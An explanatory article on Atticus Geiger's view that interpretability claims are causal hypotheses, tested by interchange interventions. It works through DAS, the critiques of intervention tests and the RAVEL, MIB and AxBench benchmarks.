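# Atticus Geiger on what interpretability needs: causal tests and benchmarks

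## Interpretability claims as causal hypotheses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A network passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results at each layer form a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers can read and change every one of those numbers, but it is harder to work out what they represent and to know whether an interpretation is correct. Atticus Geiger, a researcher in the field, treats any claim about how a network works as a causal hypothesis, a prediction about what the network will output if a particular part of the hidden state is changed. An experimenter can test the claim by making that change.

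Geiger received a doctorate in linguistics from Stanford in 2023, after degrees there in symbolic systems and computer science, and then led the Pr(Ai)²R Group, a non-profit interpretability lab. Geiger now works at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research. Stanford's *Course description* for CS 221M, an interpretability course that first ran in spring 2026, lists Geiger among the instructors. Geiger developed most of the theory with Stanford colleagues, including Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and Zhengxuan Wu. The blunter opinions about the field come from talks Geiger gave alone.

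### Predicting, controlling and understanding

Geiger (2024) gave one of those talks, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, in October 2024 at an event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He divided what interpretability might offer into the abilities to predict, control and understand models.

The standard tool for prediction is the probe, a classifier that learns to recognise a concept from a model's hidden states. For example, a probe might tell from the hidden state alone whether the input text is in French. The standard tool for control is steering, which alters hidden states while the model runs. One simple method is to average the model's hidden states over a batch of angry texts and over a batch of calm ones, then subtract the calm average from the angry one. Adding the result to the hidden state makes the model's output angrier. Geiger also discussed the sparse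 autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns without labels to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large set. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Geiger doubts that an SAE is the right tool for any of the three aims once a researcher knows which concept to look for.

Geiger considers understanding the only core goal of mechanistic interpretability. People in the field say they want to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms, and Geiger takes the phrase literally. A steering direction can make a model write angry sentences without showing the steps by which the model composes them. Geiger wants the kind of explanation people give of a laptop sorting numbers, where they name the algorithm and can say what it means for the machine to run it.

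This ranking rests partly on a definition. In the Stanford slides *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger borrowed a list of four meanings of "mechanistic" from Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe. The broadest technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, which would include probes. Geiger uses the narrow technical meaning, understanding networks through their causal mechanisms. A reader who prefers the broad meaning can ignore the ranking but must still address the argument about evidence, which does not depend on how "mechanistic" is defined.

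### From algorithm to experiment

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activation functions already give, in one sense, a full causal explanation of what it does, but that nobody can learn much from reading them. They use causal abstraction to define when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes that detail. The relation holds when a simple causal model correctly predicts how a more detailed one behaves under matching interventions. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. In the 2024 talk, Geiger used that paper's example of a network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum.

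The procedure starts by writing both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with rules that determine each variable's value from the values of its causes. For example, an algorithm that adds x, y and z might compute S = x + y and then S + z, so its causal model has three inputs, one intermediate variable and an output. In the network's causal model, the variables are the numbers in its hidden states, and the weights and activation functions define the rules.

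The next step is an alignment map, the proposed match between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. Here the map might match S to L, a certain group of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such map breaks down into three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, grouping others together, and treating different numerical values as the same value of the simpler variable.

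The experiment is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. In this example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input. Setting S to 9 on the base input changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter runs the source input, records the state of L, runs the base input, overwrites L with the recorded state and lets the computation continue. If L plays the same causal role as S, the network outputs 12.

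The replacement value always comes from a real input. In an earlier FAR.AI talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) stressed that steering differs in this respect, because it may push a hidden state to a value that no input would cause.

A single matching output proves little, so the last step is to repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the output the algorithm predicts. An exact abstraction requires a match every time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show one in a small network whose weights they set by hand. The network solves a task called hierarchical equality, in which it gets two pairs of shapes and must say whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and they checked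 by computer every combination of base and source inputs, 6,561 for a swap of one variable and 531,441 for a swap of two.

Nobody can test every case for a language model, so researchers test a sample and report a percentage. This average can mislead, because a hypothesis with a mediocre overall IIA may hold almost perfectly on some groups of inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to sort inputs by how they behave under the swaps, which can reveal such groups. Researchers also disagree about what a high IIA proves.

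The method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two models on a hard test of logical inference between sentences, which they had built from a known tree-shaped algorithm. One model, based on the language model BERT, got 88% right, and the other, an older design called an LSTM, got 46%. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found part of the algorithm's structure in the BERT model and no sign of it in the LSTM.

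### Information that a network holds but does not use

Suppose an engineer adds a neuron to the addition network. The neuron copies z, and its outgoing weights are all zero. A probe can read z from the neuron perfectly, but overwriting it will never change the network's output.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues made the argument formally, with a small network built so that information a probe finds in it plays no causal role. A probe detects a correlation between a hidden state and a concept. If the probe is powerful enough, it measures their mutual information, meaning how much an ideal observer could learn about the concept from the hidden state. The network's later layers may not use that information.

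Trained networks show the same gap. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues cited earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that a model did not need for its task. In other experiments, probes did well even on labels that researchers had assigned to words arbitrarily. Elazar's group therefore proposed deleting a property from the hidden state and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually do this by projecting the hidden state onto the directions that the probe does not use. If the model then does much worse, the deleted information contributed to its behaviour.

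Deletion is a coarse causal test. Geiger and colleagues note that it can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. An interchange intervention tests a more precise prediction. In the addition network, replacing a 3 with a 9 must raise the output by exactly 6, which general damage to the network is unlikely to do.

Geiger still recommends probes as predictors. A linear probe can also suggest where to intervene, since the directions it relies on are a reasonable first guess at where the network represents the concept, though that guess then needs its own test.

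### Choosing inputs that separate rival algorithms

The inputs in the talk's addition example don't distinguish the original hypothesis from one in which the network adds y and z first and L holds that sum. On the source input (4, 5, 6), y + z is 11. Putting 11 into L during the run on (1, 2, 3) would give 1 + 11 = 12, which the original hypothesis also predicts.

The experiment still rules out some hypotheses. If L had no influence, the output would stay at 6. If L held just one of the three inputs, the output would be 9, and if it held the whole sum, the output would be 15. But the source input exceeds the base by 3 in every position, so swapping the sum of any two inputs adds 6, and the result doesn't show which two L holds. A source of (4, 5, 7) would distinguish x + y from y + z. The output would be 9 + 3 = 12 if L holds x + y, and 1 + 12 = 13 if L holds y + z.

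| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

The new source does not distinguish y + z from x + z, but a source of (4, 6, 8) separates all the candidates in the table.

With sums, random inputs would usually expose the wrong hypothesis. If x, y and z are random digits from 0 to 9, algorithms that start with x + y and y + z predict the same output for only about 7% of pairs. Random inputs work less well for tasks with yes-or-no answers, because a wrong hypothesis can be right half the time by chance. The Stanford CS 221M lecture *Designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction* sets three conditions for a good pair. The base and the source should differ in the variable under test, swapping that variable should change the output, and swapping another variable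 should not produce the same change.

The lecture applies these conditions to hierarchical equality, using numbers instead of shapes. The base is (1, 1, 2, 3), where only the first pair is equal, so the answer is False. The source is (5, 8, 13, 21), where neither pair is equal. Swapping the first-pair variable changes the base's answer to True, while swapping the second-pair variable leaves it False, which distinguishes the two variables. But the source's own answer is True, so a part of the network that only stored the final answer would also pass the test. A second source whose own answer is False, such as (5, 8, 13, 13), can rule this out. With that source, swapping the first-pair variable still changes the base's answer, but swapping the stored answer does not. A sound test needs both sources, because the second one cannot distinguish the first-pair variable from the second-pair variable.

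In real language models, well-chosen inputs have changed what researchers concluded. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how a model answers a question about a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Earlier work on short lists had found that models look up the answer by its position in the list. The new study tested that idea against two others: that the model uses the name in the question, or that it uses a direct pointer to the answer word. The base question asked what Tim loves. In the source list, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. After the swap, the model should answer jam if it uses position, ale if it uses the name and pie if it uses the direct pointer. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays tea.

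With 20 items in the list, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the language model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A causal model that combined all three matched the language model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Pie was also the right answer to the source question, so the swap might simply have carried over a finished answer. The researchers ran a separate experiment to address this possibility. Geiger's Stanford slides list the design of such counterfactuals, meaning the paired inputs and the outputs they should produce, as essential for uncovering complex algorithms.

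### Finding a variable that no neuron holds alone

So far L has been a group of neurons. But networks often spread a variable across neurons that also carry other variables, and then swapping whole neurons can make a correct hypothesis fail the test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, and it outputs True only if both inputs are 1. It adds the values of the two hidden neurons and checks whether the total exceeds 1.8. The hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron holds a mix of both inputs.

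With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first input makes the algorithm output True. But copying the first neuron from the source gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs False. If the experimenter instead rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and rotates the result forward, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs True. The hypothesis was right, but the variable is stored along a rotated direction rather than in the first neuron.

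Nobody knows the rotation for a trained network beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS), the method the paper introduced, learns it. DAS starts with a random rotation of the hidden state and reserves some of the rotated dimensions, which form a linear subspace, for the variable. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both hidden states, copies the reserved dimensions from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the one the algorithm predicts for the same swap and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, keeping the network's weights frozen.

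Geiger's slides illustrate this with two-digit addition, where the variable is the carry. The base is 17 + 25, which carries a 1, and the source is 30 + 47, which carries nothing. Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the algorithm's output from 42 to 32. On the slide, the untrained rotation makes the network output 98, and training pushes that output towards 32.

On hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. The best alignment a brute-force search found among groups of neurons reached 60%. An alternative algorithm, in which the network stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50%, about chance.

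In a second experiment, on a BERT model trained on sentence pairs, DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". When Geiger and colleagues searched inside that subspace, it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The model had apparently stored the two words side by side, which the perfect score for the entailment relation had not shown. The equality variable in the first experiment did not split this way.

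The user of DAS has to supply the algorithm, the place to look and the size of the subspace. Later work has automated some of this, though a person still has to supply the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents Boundless DAS, a version in which gradient descent also chooses the size. In the 2024 talk, Geiger described HyperDAS, a project in which another network chooses where to intervene based on a plain-language description of the concept. He said that it worked in "a very toy setting".

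After that talk, an audience member asked whether it was a problem that most researchers checked their hypotheses in an ad hoc way, without the full formalism, even though causal abstraction had been influential since 2021. Geiger answered that the full formalism is "basically never necessary" and that anyone who can explain an idea better without it should do so. This is a large concession from someone who has spent years on the mathematics, but the addition experiment still works, since a researcher can predict a 12 and look for it without any theorem. Geiger still wanted hypotheses to be tested, and praised Redwood Research, an AI safety lab whose researchers had, in Geiger's account, held themselves to their own tests and concluded that interpretability was too hard to be a viable way forward.

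## Does passing an intervention test show that an explanation is true?

Well-chosen inputs rule out many rival hypotheses, but critics have found several ways for a wrong explanation to pass an intervention test. It can pass because the alignment map is too flexible or because the swap changes how the network works.

### When the alignment map does the work

DAS only rotates the hidden state, so it can only find variables that lie in linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction, however, allows maps of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with such unrestricted maps, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, so satisfying the definition doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

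Suppose a network has memorised the answers to all 1,000 sums of three digits and never adds x to y. Its hidden state still differs from one input to the next, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that lists the value of x + y for each hidden state. When the experimenter changes that value to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), the table must also supply a new hidden state to put back into the network. Whoever builds the table can pick one that makes the network output 12. The network then passes every test, even though the table does the addition.

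The proof requires that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it. The network must also be big enough to fit the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so they tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can bend the hidden state as well as turn it. They first tested this on hierarchical equality with a small three-layer network. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, and it passed 80% even on a network with random weights. But IIA for the algorithm that stores only the first object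 stayed near 50% with every map, perhaps because the learned map was too small.

The second task used sentences such as "Ann and Joe went out, and Joe gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task. With the flexible map, IIA was 100% at every size before any training. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. A score that stays the same whether or not the model can do the task is not evidence of how the model does it. With rotations, IIA roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

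*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. Researchers would run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and check that the trained network gives a clearly better result. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper calls the random-weights check a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well.

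The theorem no longer applies if researchers allow only rotations, but this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. In 2024, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts, Christopher Manning and Geiger found an exception in small recurrent networks they had trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude, so symbols at different positions shared the same directions. Rotations cannot separate variables stored this way, while an unrestricted map would appear to find them in any network. Researchers who want to allow for non-linear features therefore need another way to rule out bad maps.

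### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and treat it as a stronger version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle held that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program.

They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores two values. The first records whether the first pair of inputs is equal, and it has no effect on anything. The second is the final answer, which the circuit works out directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. The two values together are enough to work out whether the second pair is equal, so a map can redescribe the circuit as an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Whenever the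 experimenter changes the first-pair variable, the map also rewrites the stored answer. The redescription therefore passes the causal test, but many people would deny that the circuit runs that algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. If researchers care only about a fixed set of inputs, they can use even a contrived map to control the network, and Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm. Usually, though, researchers want to predict what a system will do with inputs they have not tried. A child who solves the task by comparing pairs should also succeed when arrows replace some of the shapes, but a lookup table built from the old inputs has no entry for arrows. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the need to predict behavior on new inputs may justify preferring linear maps, though the right restriction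 could differ between brains and artificial networks.

The evidence from Pythia fits this answer. The flexible maps worked on new test examples, but IIA was low when the test used names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test set was therefore too easy to reveal this failure. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in another currency.

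Generalisation to new inputs is a better standard than a high IIA on familiar ones, but nobody has established how different the new inputs must be. An explanation that fails on them could be wrong, or right only for a narrower range of cases.

### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping a single direction can activate a part of the network that normally does nothing. Their smallest example takes a number x and has three hidden neurons, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second would affect the output if it changed but stays at 0 for every input, and the third carries x to the output.

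With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The experimenter swaps the direction that lies halfway between the first two neurons. The states differ by 4 in the first neuron and by 0 in the second, so the swap adds 2 to each. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The experimenter would expect this output if the direction carried x, but the swap produced it by using a difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is otherwise always zero.

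Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task with two names. Using DAS, they found a direction in a layer that earlier researchers had judged unimportant. Swapping this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, even though swapping the whole layer did not reduce the preference at all. After they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, the reduction was only 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Swapping that direction reversed the model's preference on average, even after the same removal, so they accepted it as genuine.

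Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the test for illusions would also call the third neuron in the small example an illusion, because swapping that neuron gives 5, but swapping only the part of its direction that the output weights act on gives 1.8. The suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. In their own run, a direction in the residual stream reached an IIA of 70%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components that each contribute one could together change the answer.

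This dispute is now mostly over, and Geiger is listed as an author of the version of Makelov's paper published at a conference in 2024. The reply works better against the GPT-2 result than against the small network, where the diagonal direction and the third neuron would both score an IIA of 100%, so we can't use IIA to tell which of them the network uses. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is partly artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps their roles. In a real language model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, so knowing the architecture can help determine which direction the model uses.

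### States the network never reaches

In the small network, every input makes the first and third neurons equal and leaves the second at zero. The state (3, 2, 1) breaks that pattern, and so does (1, 0, 5), which results from swapping only the third neuron's value. Even when the swapped-in values come from a real input, the combined state may be one that no input would produce. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

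Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied unnatural states of this kind in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, with Geiger as one of four senior authors. In one experiment, they trained a network on mountain car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The network learned to predict the next video frame from the current frame and an action, such as accelerating left or right. It converts each frame into a list of 64 numbers. The lists from 100 runs lay along a curve, where nearby points corresponded to nearby positions of the car.

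They then fitted a smooth curve to the points and moved the hidden state from one car position to another in 20 steps. When the steps followed the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line between the same two points, the car became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post with Geiger as first author, describes "voids" between the valid states. Some straight paths also crossed another part of the curve, and the car briefly appeared at the corresponding position.

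The same happened in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, when it answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Its hidden states for the seven days form a loop. Steering around the loop moved the prediction through the days in order, while steering straight across skipped days and sometimes favoured words that are not days. On average over four such tasks, the straight path took the outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones as the curved path did. In a reverse test, the researchers searched for hidden states that would make the outputs change naturally, and the resulting path followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that straight-line steering pushed a language model's predictions away from the intended ones.

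These results support Geiger's approach, because Wurgaft and colleagues tested a claim about the shape of a representation by intervening on it. For the mountain-car task, the frames are stronger evidence than the numerical comparison, because they calculated the network's "belief" about the car's position from the hidden states themselves, which made some agreement between the two inevitable. All the tasks also involved concepts with a known order or layout, so the researchers knew how to fit the curve. The study tested steering, so it doesn't show how often interchange interventions in language models end up in similar voids.

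### A trial on systems with known explanations

It is hard to judge a test of explanations on a language model, because nobody knows the right explanation beforehand. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using ten simulated systems that people already understand. One is a gas of particles, which the gas laws describe. Others include a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers wrote the correct high-level explanation and made broken versions of it. They checked whether more than thirty metrics could tell the correct explanations from the broken ones.

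Only causal metrics did so reliably. Metrics that compared outputs, measured statistical similarity or checked what a probe could read from the system were less reliable or applied to too few systems. The result is good independent support for Geiger's claim that researchers need interventions to establish a mechanism. The support comes partly from a critic, since Tiago Pimentel, one of the researchers, also worked on the theorem about unrestricted maps.

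IIA did much worse than the best causal metrics. Méloux and colleagues built six pairs of explanations in which one of each pair had a subtle fault, and IIA detected only two of the faults. One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, and an explanation can predict every output correctly while being wrong about the steps in between. The researchers therefore conclude that even a perfect IIA score does not guarantee that an explanation is a valid abstraction.

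Another reason is that an explanation usually covers only part of a system and treats the rest as irrelevant. For example, someone who claims that the neurons in L carry x + y may assume that certain other neurons play no part in the sum. To test such assumptions, Méloux and colleagues set the omitted parts to random values and checked whether the output changed. Their new metric, the causal abstraction error, includes this check and detected all six faults, but it missed two when the check was left out.

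This corrects how Geiger and colleagues have measured success more than their definition of causal abstraction. In the 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues wrote that an IIA of 100% makes the causal model a faithful explanation "under the set of interventions we perform". The trial shows how much that qualification matters, since the set has to include changes to parts the explanation leaves out. The formal definition already requires the intermediate variables to match, which IIA does not check. But the definition lets the researcher choose which parts of the network to ignore, and that choice needs its own test.

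The extra check has a drawback, because random values can push a system into states it would never otherwise reach, as straight-line steering did with the car. In one of the six cases, this raised the error of the correct explanation and made the broken one harder to spot.

The number of tests also matters. About 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation for most of the simulated systems, but finding a fault that affects one input in a thousand takes about a thousand interventions. Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers should state which inputs and interventions a score covers and how uncertain it is. The paper gives a standard formula by which 738 randomly chosen swaps are enough to estimate an IIA to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. That guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops testing when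 it looks good.

The trial has its own limits. Only one of the ten systems was a neural network, and it was produced by a compiler rather than by training. The researchers who proposed the winning metric also designed the faults and wrote every correct alignment map by hand. With a trained network, a researcher has to find the map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their metric alone cannot rule out a map contrived to pass.

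## Judging methods by benchmarks and strong baselines

The tests described so far each evaluate a single explanation. Geiger also wants researchers to evaluate the methods that produce explanations, and to decide how before they see any results. In the 2024 talk, he asked the field to "pre-register our criterion for success", which means writing down what success at a task would look like and admitting failure if the method falls short. He accused some interpretability projects of embracing "the slipperiness of not having a defined criteria for success". A team that trains a new tool and then searches its output for something interesting will usually find something, and no result could have counted against the tool. Geiger praised Redwood Research for being realistic about what failure would look like.

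Geiger also wants every new method compared with the simplest one that might do the job. To make a language model angry, for example, a user can prompt it to be angry or fine-tune it on angry text, and software can even write the prompt. Geiger had not yet seen a setting where steering was the better choice. He suggested it might be when a prompt contains so many instructions that it would help to handle some of them through steering instead.

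Geiger helped build three benchmarks that put these demands into practice. RAVEL and MIB test faithfulness by checking whether the part of the network a method identifies plays the role the researcher claims for it. AxBench tests usefulness by checking how well a method detects a concept or makes a model express it.

### Changing one fact about a city

When a language model processes the word "Paris", its hidden state encodes several facts about the city, including its country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, with Geiger as last author) tests whether interpretability methods can find the part of that state that encodes one of these facts and none of the others.

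The test is an interchange intervention, with a sentence about Tokyo as the source and "Paris is in the continent of" as the base. If the swapped part carries the continent, the model should answer Asia. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with French. A method's score is the average of how often the target fact changes as predicted and how often the other facts stay the same. A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, with 0% on the target fact and 100% on the rest.

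The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, using entities held out of training. DAS scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS also trained to leave the other facts unchanged scored 60.1%. Selecting individual neurons scored 52.2%. A probe scored 48.8% and an SAE 48.6%, no better than changing nothing. Swapping the whole hidden state scored 40.5%.

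A score of 100% may be impossible, so the best score may be better than it looks. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The model may store each pair together, in which case a faithful method should fail to separate them.

### Circuits and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks include the two-name task from the previous section, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark fixes which inputs researchers swap and keeps some test data hidden so that nobody can tune a method to it.

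One track evaluates circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections meant to account for its behaviour on a task. To test a circuit, researchers keep it running normally and replace everything else with its state on a different input. Suppose the full model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, and this gap is 3 points with the circuit alone and 0 with every component replaced. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Larger circuits tend to do better, so the researchers repeat the measurement at sizes from 0.1% of the network upwards. One of the track's two scores is the average distance between faithfulness and a perfect 1 across these sizes, so lower is better.

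Random circuits scored around 0.7, where lower is better. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, scored 0.04 or less on the two-names task in all four models, but 0.22 for Llama on the harder science questions. Measuring each connection's effect exactly is far slower and was sometimes much worse, scoring 0.49 against 0.02 for one model on the two-names task. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The slow method takes so much compute that they ran it on fewer examples, and effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

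The other track tests how well methods locate a variable from a proposed algorithm, mostly scoring them by IIA. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter there. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with neurons and with features from publicly available SAEs, training a filter to select the subset of neurons or features that best matched each variable. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

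| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Answer position, science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Continent of a city (from RAVEL) | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Carried digit in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS has an advantage because it builds its features by training on the same kind of swaps that the benchmark uses to score methods. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised by its lead and treat its performance as an upper limit for methods that learn features without labels. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative, since both went through the same supervised selection. On these variables, SAE features were generally no better than neurons and often worse, even though an SAE is supposed to divide the hidden state into more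 meaningful units.

The carried digit is an example of a hypothesis that failed a fixed test. No method found it convincingly in Llama, and results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues reported this as a poor result, as Geiger's rule requires. A fixed criterion prevents researchers from calling such a result a success, but they still can't tell from it whether the hypothesized algorithm or the search method was at fault. The models may add without ever representing a carry, or they may store it in a non-linear form that these methods miss.

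Other teams then tried to beat these results in a public competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several existing methods worked well, as did discarding connections that helped on some data samples and hurt on others. No method did best on every task and measure.

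Only one team entered the track on variables. It added a non-linear step to the training of DAS and raised the average IIA for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but did no better than ordinary DAS on the carried digit. The organisers warned that a flexible map might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, which Sutter and colleagues had proved could happen. Such a map can still rank highly on a leaderboard based on IIA. The two-names task would have been a good check, but the team did not enter it. MIB's hidden test for that task uses names that never appear in the training data, and flexible maps had failed on new names in Sutter's experiments.

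### Comparing steering with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), with Geiger as third author, made the comparison with simple methods that Geiger had asked for. It tested two layers each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the published labels of SAE features. Another language model wrote training texts containing each concept, and the model to be steered wrote ordinary answers without it. This gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept.

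In the detection test, a method has to recognise texts that contain the concept. Some of the texts without it are deliberately confusing, because they use a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0. This matters because steering too hard can make a model repeat "bridge, bridge, bridge",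 which might get a 2 for the concept but should score 0 overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
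| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won the steering test easily, and the SAE lost to simple supervised methods in both tests. The two SAE rows suggest that it lost for different reasons in each. In detection, choosing the feature with labelled examples closed most of the gap, so the main problem was a poor match between features and labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels were partly to blame for the SAE's results. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, however. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

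The ranking has changed since then. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointed out that some SAE features respond to a word in the input without making the model more likely to produce it. They boosted each feature once and kept the features that made their associated words more likely. With the strictest filter they tried on AxBench, the SAE score in layer 20 of the 9B model rose to 0.546, from 0.293 in their own unfiltered run and 0.191 in the original study. That is close to LoRA's 0.602 but about half of prompting's 1.075. The comparison also favors the SAE somewhat, because the new average leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter.

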